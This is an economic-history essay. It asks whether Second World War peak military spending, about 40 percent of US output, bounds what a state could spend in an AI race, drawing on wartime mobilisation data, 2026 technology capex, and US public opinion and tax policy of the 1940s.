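# Wartime Peak Spending as an Upper Bound on State Investment in AI

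## The claim and the figures behind it

A country's wartime peak spending is the largest share of its output that it put into a war in any one year. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) puts the Second World War peak at 76 percent for Japan, 55 percent for Britain and 42 percent for the United States. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), no other American government programme since 1929 has come near the scale of that war effort. People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes use such figures to judge how much a frightened government could spend, and so how far an AI race between states could go, because advanced AI models need very large amounts of specialised chips, data centres and electricity.

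The argument is that the wartime peak is the most a state could put into AI, because no motive is stronger than survival. Governments that thought the survival of the state was at stake diverted 40 percent of output or more to war. An existential race in AI, in which a government believes that losing would end the state or its independence, would put that government in the same position. American output ran at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a release from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Forty percent of that is about $13.2 trillion a year.

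"Upper bound" can mean three things here, which may differ in size. The economic limit is the largest share of output that an economy can divert without breaking down. The political limit is the largest share that a government can divert through consent or coercion; taxpayers and workers may refuse long before the economy fails. The supply limit is the level of spending beyond which more money raises the price of AI inputs (chips, power, skilled engineers) more than their quantity.

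If a country's economy kept working at its peak share of war spending, its economic limit was at least that high. The American economy of 1944 could divert at least 42 percent, but that figure doesn't show how much more it could have diverted. The German and Japanese peaks come closer to showing an upper limit, because both economies collapsed soon afterward. But bombing, blockade and invasion did much of the damage, so it's hard to say what the diversion alone would have done.

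The economic limit also differs from country to country. In Harrison's account, war economies break down because industry turns to weapons and has less to sell to peasants in exchange for food. Food then stops reaching the towns, and a poor state lacks the administration to manage the shortage by rationing. In the First World War, Russia collapsed first, then Austria-Hungary, then Germany, from poorest to richest. The Soviet Union is the exception, since it was poor and did not collapse in 1941. If Harrison is right about the general pattern, a peak from the 1940s may understate what a much richer state could divert today.

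The war figures are of little use for judging the supply limit, because war money bought so many different things. According to Harrison's tables, in 1944 the United States had 11.4 million people in uniform, and its factories and shipyards turned out 74,100 combat aircraft, 20,500 tanks and self-propelled guns and 2,247 major naval vessels. Aircraft output had tripled in two years. AI money buys a much narrower range of goods. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, and notes that a plant for leading-edge chips costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on know-how that rivals find hard to copy. So using a wartime case means answering three separate questions: whether the economy held, whether the population went along, and whether suppliers could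 turn the extra money into extra goods.

### Where war resources come from

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. The military share is a state's military spending in a year divided by its GDP that year. Older sources often divide by the closely related gross national product (GNP) or national income instead. Changes in a share are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 10 to 40 percent is 30 percentage points.

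Harrison treats GDP as setting the upper limit on the production potentially available for war. That is a very loose limit, since people have to eat. A simple piece of accounting makes it tighter. Everything a country uses in a year is what it produces plus what it receives from abroad, less what it sends abroad. Call output Y, net supplies from abroad F, war use W, civilian consumption C (including civilian government services) and investment I, meaning new houses, factories and machines. Then

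W = Y + F − C − I

War use can therefore grow in only four ways: the country produces more, gets more from abroad, consumes less or invests less.

The powers of the Second World War drew on these sources in very different proportions. American GDP in 1944 was nearly twice its 1938 level, so much of the American war effort came from new output. Soviet GDP fell by about a quarter between 1941 and 1942, from 359 to 274 billion international dollars at 1990 prices, while the military share more than doubled, so the war effort had to draw on the civilian economy, with help from Allied aid. Germany took supplies from the countries it occupied. Harrison estimates that it took 30 to 40 percent of the wartime national products of France, the Netherlands and Norway.

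The military share alone does not show any of this. Take an invented economy that produces 100, spends 2 on its military and has no net supplies from abroad. If the government raises the military share to 40 percent and output stays at 100, consumption and investment together fall from 98 to 60, a cut of 39 percent. If output rises to 150, the military gets 60 and civilians keep 90, a cut of 8 percent. For civilians to lose nothing, output would have to grow by 63 percent, since 98 is 60 percent of 163. A country with many idle workers and factories can quickly achieve part of that growth by putting them to use, without cutting civilian output. In Harrison's judgement, the United States had far more unused capacity in 1938 than the other great powers, which is one reason to be careful about applying its 42 percent to another decade.

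Supplies from abroad also distort the share. If a country counts donated tanks among its military outlays, W rises but Y does not, so the military share goes up even though nobody at home has given up anything more.

### The six great powers, 1939 to 1944

Harrison's military shares, in percent:

| Power | Divided by | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
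| United States | GNP | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | net national expenditure | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union (constant prices) | GNP | no figure | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | GNP | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | no figure |
| Italy | GDP | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | no figure |
| Japan | GDP | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |

The Soviet row uses constant prices, which value output at the prices of one fixed year (1937 here) so that only quantities change. The other rows use current prices, meaning each year's own prices. The choice makes little difference for the United States and Germany. At constant prices, the American share in 1944 is 45 percent instead of 42, and the German figures change by at most one percentage point. But the Soviet burden was far lower at current prices than at prewar prices, because weapons became cheaper during the war and food became more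 expensive. Harrison had no constant-price figures for Japan or Italy and says there is no way of knowing whether their current-price shares, including the Japanese 76 percent, are too high or too low.

The denominators differ too. The British shares are of net national expenditure, which excludes depreciation and is smaller than GDP, so they are somewhat higher than shares of GDP would be. Other series for the United States give slightly different peaks, although the St. Louis Fed, dividing by GDP, also finds more than 40 percent in both 1943 and 1944. Harrison has no German figure for 1944, only an estimate that the share probably reached three quarters.

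Five of the six powers passed 40 percent. Italy's share never exceeded 23 percent, and it was falling in 1943, when the front line reached Italian territory. Harrison attributes the low share to the loss of imports, above all coal and oil. Fear for survival was therefore not enough to produce a high share, so the claim about AI should be that such fear can produce one in a country with the means.

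The speed of the rise matters as much as the peak in a race that might last only a few years. Harrison calculates each power's largest two-year increase in the military share of output. The share rose by 44 percentage points in the Soviet Union (1940 to 1942), 43 in Japan (1942 to 1944), 38 in Britain, 31 or 32 in the United States depending on the prices used (1941 to 1943), 29 in Germany and 15 in Italy. Japan's rise came when the war was already going badly, and collapse followed. The American case is less alarming, but the military share was already 11 percent in the year before the rise began.

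### AI spending in 2026

Most visible AI spending is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power plants. Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, spend the most on AI data centres. After their first-quarter results, their capex plans for 2026 totalled as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The total has hardly changed since. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular count of these companies' spending, puts their guidance after the third quarter at $720–740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta.

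That is 2.2 percent of the $33.0 trillion GDP. The Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, as RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reported, but this adds only about 0.2 percent to GDP and doesn't change the share. Spending is now running at a higher rate. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and four quarters at that rate would come to 2.5 percent of GDP. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars in 2027, about 3 percent of present GDP, is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

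By coincidence, the American military share was also 2 percent in 1940, three years before it reached 42 percent. The 2.2 percent figure measures something different, though, and needs several corrections before it can be compared with a military share.

The published figures cover all capital spending because the companies do not consistently disclose the AI part, as Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) explains. Executives say that AI demand drives most of the spending on data centres and servers, but the non-AI part of capital spending can still be large. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total.

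Part of the money also leaves the country. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the big cloud companies build data centres worldwide, that roughly half of global data-centre capacity is in the United States, and that firms abroad, mostly in Asia, make the chips and assemble many of the servers. In the identity, a good part of today's AI investment therefore comes from F, supplies from abroad, rather than American output. This is convenient in peacetime, but it would be a serious weakness in a conflict that cut the shipping lanes to Taiwan or Korea, as dependence on imports was for wartime Italy and Japan.

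The four-company total is also too small because it omits other companies and some costs. Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, according to the Khaleej Times, and SpaceX planned $88.1 billion for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Adding both brings the total to at most about 2.7 percent of GDP, though the years don't match and the SpaceX figure includes any spending on rockets. Capex also leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity, while military outlays in the 1940s included soldiers' pay and fuel. The physicist Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, warns in general terms that corporate capex, venture capital and public research funding are different statistical categories, and that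 comparing them can exaggerate how exceptional AI investment is.

There are already small signs of a supply limit at 2 percent. Meta raised its 2026 budget in April partly because component prices had gone up, Business Standard reported, so some of the increase bought no extra computing capacity. Microsoft then cut its plan by $5 billion in October because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries" (quoted in Fitzgerald). Neither episode shows that the industry can't expand further. But Meta's shows why it matters whether AI spending is measured in current or constant prices, because a buyer who bids up the price of chips increases its share of GDP at current prices even if it gets no more chips.

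All of this is private money, and the companies have nearly reached the limit of what they can pay for out of earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion on capex against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending had exceeded the cash their businesses generated. Money for further growth has to come from reserves, from lenders and shareholders, or from someone else, possibly a government.

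Current federal spending on AI is much harder to establish. Company guidance leaves out public money, and the national accounts have no line for AI, which Carpinelli and colleagues say sits inside broader categories such as software, computer equipment and research. Adding federal contracts to capex would count some spending twice, because an agency that rents computing capacity is paying for data centres that the capex total already includes. The public starting point for the claim is therefore unknown, and the private figure of 2.2 percent of GDP is not a substitute for it. To reach even 1 percent of GDP, a federal programme would have to spend about $330 billion a year, a little under half of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026.

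## United States, 1940–1945: how the war came to take 40 percent of output

The Commerce Department's statistical agency publishes both halves of the American military share. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* gives what the federal government bought for national defence in each calendar year, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* gives output. Dividing one by the other yields this series:

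| Year | Defence purchases ($ billion) | GDP ($ billion) | Share (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 1.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| 1940 | 2.8 | 102.9 | 2.7 |
| 1941 | 15.4 | 129.3 | 11.9 |
| 1942 | 53.5 | 166.0 | 32.2 |
| 1943 | 86.8 | 203.1 | 42.7 |
| 1944 | 97.3 | 224.4 | 43.3 |
| 1945 | 84.8 | 228.0 | 37.2 |
| 1946 | 28.0 | 227.5 | 12.3 |

The war's share of output rose by 31 percentage points between 1941 and 1943, the same rise that Harrison finds, and 20 of those points came in 1942. Quarterly figures cover purchases by all levels of government, not only defence. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Government Purchases of Goods and Services, Total for United States*, these purchases rose from an annual rate of $33.2 billion in the last quarter of 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, to $78.4 billion in the last quarter of 1942. The increase equals 27 percent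 of 1942 GDP. Purchases then grew more slowly, from $85.2 billion to $92.4 billion during 1943.

### Why sources say 37, 40 or 43 percent

The share also depends on what its compiler divided by what. For 1944 the published choices run from 36 to 54 percent:

| Military spending | Divided by | Share in 1944 (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget outlays, fiscal year | GDP | 36 |
| Military outlays, 1939 prices | GNP | 39.9 |
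| Military outlays, current prices, older accounts | GNP | 41.9 |
| Defence purchases, current prices, today's accounts | GDP | 43.3 |
| Military outlays, 1958 prices | GNP | 45 |
| Military outlays, less net exports | net national product | 47 |
| Military outlays | net national product | 54 |

The low figures come from federal budget outlays, the cash that the Treasury paid out in a fiscal year. In the 1940s the fiscal year ran from July to June. The historian Christopher Tassava, in a survey of the American war economy, divides these outlays by GDP and gets 36 percent for 1944 and 37 percent for 1945. Fiscal years distort the figures most when spending is climbing. His figure for 1942 is 16 percent, half the calendar-year share, because fiscal 1942 began five months before Pearl Harbor.

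By 1944 spending had levelled off, so timing explains much less of the gap and definitions matter more. For instance, the Bureau of Economic Analysis now includes the yearly depreciation of the government's ships, aircraft and bases in defence purchases. The budget omits this charge because the Treasury never pays it in cash.

The 40 percent figure has at least two sources. Tassava repeats the historian Alan Milward's estimate that war production reached 40 percent of GNP in 1943. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, which predates the article behind the six-power table, gives 41.9 percent of GNP for 1944 at current prices and 39.9 percent at 1939 prices. The 45 percent in his later work uses 1958 prices, so the constant-price share depends on the base year and on how statisticians measure the price of a bomber over time. Using GDP instead of GNP changes the share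 by less than a tenth of a percentage point, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross National Product* puts 1944 GNP at $224.8 billion and GDP at $224.4 billion.

War spending is a much larger share of net national product than of GNP because net national product leaves out depreciation and, as Harrison measures it, indirect taxes, which together came to more than a fifth of American GNP in wartime. Harrison uses net national product to compare the United States and Britain on the same basis, and he separates the war effort a country paid for from the war effort its own forces used. In 1944 the United States paid for a war effort equal to 54 percent of its net national product. Harrison subtracts net exports, mostly weapons and supplies for the Allies, to get the 47 percent used by American forces. Lend-Lease, the programme that sent those supplies, came to about 15 percent of American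 military spending.

The claim about AI is based on multiplying a wartime spending share by today's GDP, so only estimates measured as shares of GDP apply, and these range from 36 to 43 percent. "About 40 percent" is therefore less precise than it sounds. At today's output of $33.0 trillion, the difference between 37 and 43 percent is about $2 trillion a year, nearly three times what the four big technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

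### Where the resources came from

Using household spending from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, one can split GDP into war, consumption and everything else:

| Percent of GDP | 1939 | 1941 | 1943 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence purchases | 1.8 | 11.9 | 42.7 |
| Household consumption | 71.9 | 62.7 | 49.2 |
| Private investment, civilian government and net exports | 26.3 | 25.4 | 8.1 |

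Up to 1941 the rise in the military share came almost entirely out of the consumption share. Over the next two years the share going to investment and civilian government fell by 17 points and the consumption share fell by 14. Household spending still rose in dollars, from $67.2 billion in 1939 to $99.9 billion in 1943, because total output was growing, though part of the increase was inflation. Spending on investment and civilian government (the bottom row of the table) halved between 1941 and 1943, from $32.9 billion to $16.4 billion, even before allowing for inflation. The economic historian Robert Higgs puts the fall in real private investment over those two years at 64 percent. That figure overstates the fall in building, since the government was paying for new factories and shipyards itself, and the accounts place many of them under defence.

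Much of the new output came from people who had not been working. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940, or 14.6 percent of the civilian labour force, to 0.7 million in 1944, according to Tassava's employment table. Civilian employment rose by 6.4 million, and the armed forces grew from under half a million, according to the St. Louis Fed, to the 11.4 million in Harrison's tables. Together, these increases put about 17.4 million more people in work or in uniform. The fall in unemployment accounts for about 7.5 million of them. The other ten million or so had been outside the labour force, at home, in school or retired, or had reached working age since 1940. People also worked longer, with the average week in manufacturing rising from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944. The number of unemployed therefore understates how much labour an economy can draw on when the government wants it badly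 enough and jobs are plentiful.

It is less certain how much of the war this growth covered, because estimates of the growth differ. In the wartime estimates that Harrison uses, real output grew by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944, and he calculates that this covered two-thirds of the increase in war outlays. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, output grew by 92 percent. On this index, if output in 1939 is set at 100, the military took about 2 that year and 83 of the 192 produced in 1944. Output therefore rose by 92 and military use by 81, so growth more than covered the war, and civilians as a whole gave up nothing.

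But 1939 was a depression year, so comparing with it makes wartime nonwar output look stronger. On the same index, nonwar output was 113 in 1941, 102 in 1943 and 109 in 1944. Even in the official accounts, the civilian economy as a whole shrank by about 10 percent between 1941 and 1943.

### The dispute over civilian living standards

Consumption did not account for the shrinkage in the official accounts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Personal Consumption Expenditures* shows consumption falling by 2.4 percent in 1942 and then growing by 2.8 percent in each of the next two years, which left it about 3 percent higher in 1944 than in 1941. Harrison likewise writes in his 1988 article that household consumption continued to rise and that the United States never became a shortage economy. But the population grew by more than 1 percent a year, so consumption per person was roughly unchanged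 over the three years.

If the price index understated prices by a few percent, the 3 percent gain in consumption was really a loss, and there are good reasons to suspect that it did. The government held down prices by law from 1942. Sellers responded by cutting quality or selling on the black market, and some goods disappeared altogether. An index built from the legal prices would miss most of this. The economists Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff estimated that the official index for the whole economy understated prices by 4.9 percent in 1944, and Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz estimated 7.7 percent. The first correction turns the gain into a loss of about 2 percent, and the second into a loss of about 4 percent. Higgs, using Friedman and Schwartz's prices, found that real consumption per person fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and did not regain its 1941 level until after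 the war. He adds that people were working longer hours, often far from home and in more dangerous jobs, to get those goods.

Consumption per head arguably understates how civilians fared. The army fed and clothed millions of soldiers out of the military budget, so that spending is in the war figures and not in consumption. According to Tassava's table, the civilian population of working age fell by 6.7 million between 1941 and 1944, so the goods in the shops went to fewer people and consumption per civilian did better than consumption per head. Higgs replied that this credits civilians with a gain made by sending the other consumers off to fight, and that total consumption is overstated anyway. His reply is a fair point about welfare, but to work out how much the civilian economy gave up, it seems right to count the soldiers' food somewhere.

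A deeper disagreement is whether weapons belong in output at all. Before the war, as the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three* recounts, Commerce Department economists tracked national income and did not count defence, which they treated as an intermediate product, something used up in making other things. GNP, the denominator of the military share, began as a tool for planning the war. The economists needed to judge whether the economy could support the president's proposed defence budget of $56 billion for 1943, so they measured all final products, including defence, and produced the first estimate in January 1942.

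Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, thought Commerce made too little allowance for inflation and for the overpricing of some war goods. He also left soldiers' pay and subsistence out of his revised series. He accepted military equipment as final output, but only because in a life-and-death war a country has two purposes, victory as well as its people's welfare. Higgs rejects even that exception. He regards defence as a maintenance cost, like repairing a house in stormy weather, and so he subtracts all of it. Their results, with 1939 as 100, are far apart:

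| Real output | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official accounts today | 128 | 178 | 192 | 168 |
| Kuznets, revised series | 122 | 133 | 136 | 151 |
| Higgs, all war spending removed | 119 | 102 | 105 | 145 |

The official series shows a wartime boom followed by a slump, whereas Higgs finds stagnation followed by recovery after the war. Higgs also argues that nobody can sensibly add up tanks and bread in an economy where officials, not prices, decided what factories made. That objection would apply to any estimate of the military share of output from the period, including the British and Soviet ones.

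The dispute matters less for the 40 percent figure than the table suggests. If the true value of weapons was a fifth lower than the accounts show, the 1944 share drops from 43 to 38 percent. If the weapons figure is right but civilians got 7.7 percent fewer goods than the accounts show, the Friedman and Schwartz figure, the share rises to 45 percent. Neither correction moves the share far from 40 percent.

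Counting workers avoids the problem of prices. Harrison cites an estimate that by June 1944 the armed forces and war work had absorbed 40 percent of the American workforce. On a narrower definition of war industry, he gets 35 percent for 1943. So it seems safe to say that about two fifths of the country's working effort went to the war. Higgs instead revises the estimate of what civilians gave up. The official accounts imply that a country with idle workers can fight a huge war with almost no sacrifice by civilians, but his imply that living standards must stagnate or fall for several years, even when one worker in seven is unemployed at the start.

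### How the government moved the resources

The early mobilization was disorderly. From 1939 President Roosevelt created one preparedness agency after another, but none could control the army and navy's buying. According to Harrison, the huge rise in war production during the first year of the war was almost entirely unregulated. Agencies with overlapping powers competed with one another and with private firms for the same factories. By mid-1942 they had issued war contracts worth more than the GNP of 1941, while defence purchases for the whole of 1942 came to only $53.5 billion. A coherent division of work among the agencies took about eighteen months to emerge.

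The central agency was the War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former Sears Roebuck executive. Its most important decision about the limits of war production came out of the "feasibility dispute", in which the military wanted more for 1943 than Nelson's civilian officials thought the economy could deliver. Nelson argued that "all-out" production would damage the country's ability to keep producing after 1943, and in late 1942 he persuaded the services to scale back their demands. The share of output that the United States devoted to the war in 1943 was therefore partly a choice, since planners thought a higher share was possible for a while but would reduce output later. The dispute is the closest thing in the American record to evidence of the economic limit.

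Nelson's board then had to decide who got which materials. Officials had mostly relied on priority ratings, which determined which orders a steel mill filled first but did not limit how many orders could carry the top rating. In late 1942 the board created the Controlled Materials Plan. Officials estimated the coming quarter's supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the agencies buying for the war, such as the army, the navy and the Maritime Commission. Each agency divided its quota among its main contractors, who passed part of it to their suppliers. Almost every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, so by rationing them the board could control production without approving every order.

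Tassava's output indices show why metal was the natural bottleneck. With 1939 as 100, munitions output reached 3,803 in 1943 and aircraft output 2,842. Aluminium reached only 561, and steel, already a very large industry, only 202. Because steel output only doubled while munitions output rose 38-fold, much of the steel for weapons had to be diverted from civilian products such as cars.

Carmakers were slow to give up civilian production. In 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that they convert to making aircraft, but the companies refused, and many federal officials sided with them. Tassava explains that executives in many industries feared losing customers to competitors who did not convert. The government removed this fear in early 1942 by stopping all civilian car production, but the car companies did not contribute substantially to aircraft production until 1943. Conversion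 took about a year even though the industry was experienced and by then willing, and the government had closed its main market.

The government financed two thirds of the investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between July 1940 and June 1945, by Higgs's account, and encouraged most of the rest with tax concessions and other subsidies. It built factories through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal company that kept ownership and leased them to the firms that ran them, so companies that did not expect peacetime buyers for so many bombers did not bear the commercial risk. Merchant shipbuilding expanded first. The industry built only 71 ships between 1930 and 1936, but yards sponsored by the Maritime Commission delivered 106 between 1938 and 1940 and almost as many again in 1941. Harrison notes that some new defence plants in both the United States and Britain could not operate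 once they were finished, because they had no labour or materials.

In May 1943 Roosevelt put the whole mobilization effort under an Office of War Mobilization, headed by James Byrnes, who settled disputes between the War Production Board and the military. By then the war's share of output was near its peak. The government controlled labor less tightly than its allies did, and never directed industrial workers to particular jobs or imposed universal compulsory service. Harrison concludes that the United States never came close to mobilizing too much. If he is right, the American peak was below the country's economic limit at the time, though the feasibility dispute suggests not very far below.

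### What the money bought

The national accounts divide defence purchases into investment, which means long-lived equipment and buildings, and current spending. DBnomics, a site that republishes official statistics, carries the investment total in DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)*, and a narrower series that matches construction in DBnomics' *National defense (line 8)*. Subtracting gives the rest:

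| $ billion | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bases, factories and other construction | 3.6 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Ships, aircraft, vehicles and other equipment | 3.8 | 16.1 | 32.3 | 34.3 |
| Pay, food, ammunition, fuel, services and wear | 8.0 | 27.1 | 48.7 | 60.5 |

Construction peaked in 1942, at 6 percent of GDP, and had fallen by three quarters two years later. Equipment from the new plants and yards came later, and current spending grew fastest at the end, as the forces expanded and fought. A state that wants capacity quickly has to pay for buildings well before they produce anything it can use.

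Other estimates split the total by type of purchase. Harrison's 1988 article reproduces the economist Raymond Goldsmith's estimate that in 1944 the United States made $42 billion worth of combat munitions, including ships and aircraft, equal to about 19 percent of GDP. Harrison also calculates that the country spent 3.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay in 1942 and 2.4 times as much in 1944. If both calculations cover roughly the same munitions, pay in 1944 was about $17 billion to $18 billion, or 8 percent of GDP. The remaining $38 billion or so covered the charge for wear and items such as food, clothing, fuel, transport and construction.

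Aircraft and ships were the main military hardware. From December 1941 to August 1945, American industry delivered 192,000 combat aircraft and 8,812 major naval vessels, according to Harrison's 1998 tables. No single design made up more than a modest share of this output.

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, is the wartime programme that people most often compare with AI. The usual estimate is that it took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year. In 1944 that share would have been about $0.9 billion, less than 1 percent of the government's defence spending. The project was not short of money. Harrison describes the resources that Britain and the United States gave it as major, but success was uncertain, and until a bomb existed the Allies had to outproduce their enemies in ordinary weapons. The four big technology companies' capex, at 2.2 percent of GDP, is already more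 than five times the Manhattan Project's share.

The wartime figure of 40 percent is the cost of the entire war, including soldiers' food. An AI programme would be one part of such a total, because a government that feared for its survival would still want an army, a navy and ordinary weapons, and probably more of them. American defence purchases were 3.7 percent of GDP in 2024 without any such emergency. The closest wartime counterpart to spending on data centres and chips is defence investment in construction and equipment, which peaked at 19 percent of GDP in 1943, and even that covered everything from airfields to aircraft carriers.

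The economy has grown, so the same share of output would also be a much larger sum today. The St. Louis Fed puts total American defence spending from 1940 to 1945 at a little over $5 trillion in 2019 dollars. Forty percent of present output is $13.2 trillion a year, roughly twice that total after adjusting for inflation since 2019.

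## Why Americans accepted the wartime burden

The United States held contested elections throughout the war, so spending 40 percent of its output on the war depended on the consent of taxpayers, workers and members of Congress. The period between the fall of France in June 1940 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 comes close to a natural test of what persuaded them, because most Americans recognised a serious threat but nobody had yet attacked them. A government that feared losing an AI race would probably start from a similar position.

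### Threat without attack, 1940–41

Defence purchases rose from 2.7 percent of GDP in 1940 to 11.9 percent in 1941. Spending was still rising at the end of 1941, so the share just before the attack on Pearl Harbor was above the annual average, probably in the mid-teens.

Congress readily approved defence spending. Roosevelt's January 1940 budget assumed almost $2 billion for the coming fiscal year, according to Tax Notes (2022). By August the expected figure was $5 billion, and Congress had approved some $14 billion, including money for later years. It created the country's first peacetime draft in September and passed Lend-Lease in March 1941. Congress was slower to raise taxes, ignoring Roosevelt's January 1940 request for $460 million and acting only as the war in Europe spread. The tax acts of 1940 and 1941 then raised rates on companies and high incomes and lowered the income at which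 people started paying. The number of returns showing taxable income rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 1940 to 7.9 million in fiscal 1941, partly because more people had jobs.

The pollster George Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether it was more important to keep out of the war or to help England win, even at the risk of entering it. He also asked how they would vote on going to war. The results below come from *Voters say* (1941), a column by Gallup's institute, from Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941*, and from Gallup's 1941 results on ibiblio, an online archive.

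| Percent | Help England, even at the risk of war | Vote to enter the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 1940 | 36 | no figure |
| September 1940 | 52 | no figure |
| January 1941 | 60 | 12 |
| March 1941 | 67 | 17 |
| May 1941 | 61 | 21 |

Support for taking risks nearly doubled in ten months, but support for fighting hardly changed. As France fell, Gallup found that 79 percent would vote to stay out of the war, and almost eight in ten still wanted to stay out in the summer of 1941. Yet in June 1940, 65 percent expected Germany to start a war against the United States sooner or later if it defeated England and France.

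Rauchway (2025), in *Historians and the isolationists*, argues that the question about voting for war, taken alone, makes the public look more reluctant than it was. In early November 1941, 70 percent said they would favour war against Germany if the country's leaders and military advisers said that nothing else would defeat it. If Rauchway is right, Roosevelt already had most of the consent he needed, and Pearl Harbor only determined the timing. But people could answer a hypothetical question without committing to anything, and the margins were much thinner on concrete questions. In late July 1941, 50 percent wanted the army to keep drafted men beyond their first year and 45 percent wanted it to release them. In August the House of Representatives approved the extension by a single vote.

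Americans were more open to economic controls than to fighting. In the spring of 1941, 68 percent told Gallup that they wanted the government to freeze prices until the European war ended, and 52 percent supported freezing wages too. Sixty-eight percent said they would work longer hours at the same hourly pay to speed up defence production. Fifty-one percent supported an income tax on every family not on relief, however little it earned, though respondents on low incomes opposed it by 48 to 44 percent. A third of respondents were then paying for something by instalment, and 43 percent favoured a ban on buying that way, while 49 percent opposed it.

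The government had not yet asked for much, though. Between 1939 and 1941 GDP rose by $35.9 billion and defence purchases by $13.7 billion, so growth covered the build-up more than twice over, even if some of that growth was inflation. Fear alone could therefore raise defence spending in a rich democracy to about 12 percent of GDP while idle workers supplied the extra output. Nobody knows how much further fear would have raised it once civilians had to give things up, because the attack on Pearl Harbor came first.

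Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, with one dissenting vote. In January 1942 Roosevelt proposed a defence budget for the coming fiscal year equal to about a third of 1942 GDP. The military share of GDP rose 20 points that year to 32.2 percent, partly because factories and shipyards that the government had ordered in 1940 and 1941 were starting to deliver. But Pearl Harbor had also changed the debate. Tax Notes describes military spending as more or less a given in the wartime tax debates, which were about who should pay.

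### Taxes, bonds and cheap money

When a government mobilizes a fully employed economy, the workers it pays to build bombers want to spend their wages, but shops have fewer goods to sell. The government can tax the wages away or persuade workers to lend them back. If it does neither, prices rise unless it controls them.

The income tax was a large part of this. Before the war it fell mainly on the well-to-do. Tax Notes lists the changes law by law. The lowest rate below is the normal tax, which everyone with taxable income paid, plus the lowest surtax.

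| Law | Exemption, single person | Exemption, married couple | Lowest income tax rate (percent) | Top excess profits rate (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 1940 acts | $1,000 | $2,500 | 4 | none |
| 1940 acts | $800 | $2,000 | 4 | 50 |
| Revenue Act of 1941 | $750 | $1,500 | 10 | 60 |
| Revenue Act of 1942 | $500 | $1,200 | 19 | 90 |

The 1942 act also added a 5 percent tax on income above $624, which lawmakers called the "victory tax" to link it to the war. Before the 1940 acts, a childless couple with one earner making $3,000 a year owed $20 (4 percent of $500). In 1943 they owed $342 in income tax (19 percent of $1,800) plus about $119 in victory tax. Leaving aside some small credits, the total was 15 percent of their income. By 1944 the lowest rate was 23 percent and the top rate was 94 percent.

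Some in Congress wanted a national sales tax instead, because it would have discouraged spending directly. Roosevelt objected that it would fall hardest on the poor, and he won. Before the war, the public had also preferred an income tax to a sales tax, by 54 to 30.

The number of people who had to pay federal taxes rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, according to Tassava. The Museum of American Finance says 60 percent of the workforce paid by then, compared with 13 percent in the First World War. People had been paying the previous year's tax in quarterly instalments, which suited a small group of wealthy taxpayers with savings but not tens of millions of wage earners. Treasury officials therefore wanted employers to deduct the tax from each pay packet, as they already did for Social Security contributions.

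Switching to withholding meant that people would have owed tax on their 1942 and 1943 income at the same time, and many had not saved for it. Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's and chair of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, proposed forgiving a whole year's tax. Roosevelt thought this was a gift to the rich, who owed the most. The Current Tax Payment Act of June 1943 cancelled 75 percent of the smaller of the two years' bills and introduced general withholding. Most taxpayers therefore received a large discount when they moved to a much more effective system of collection.

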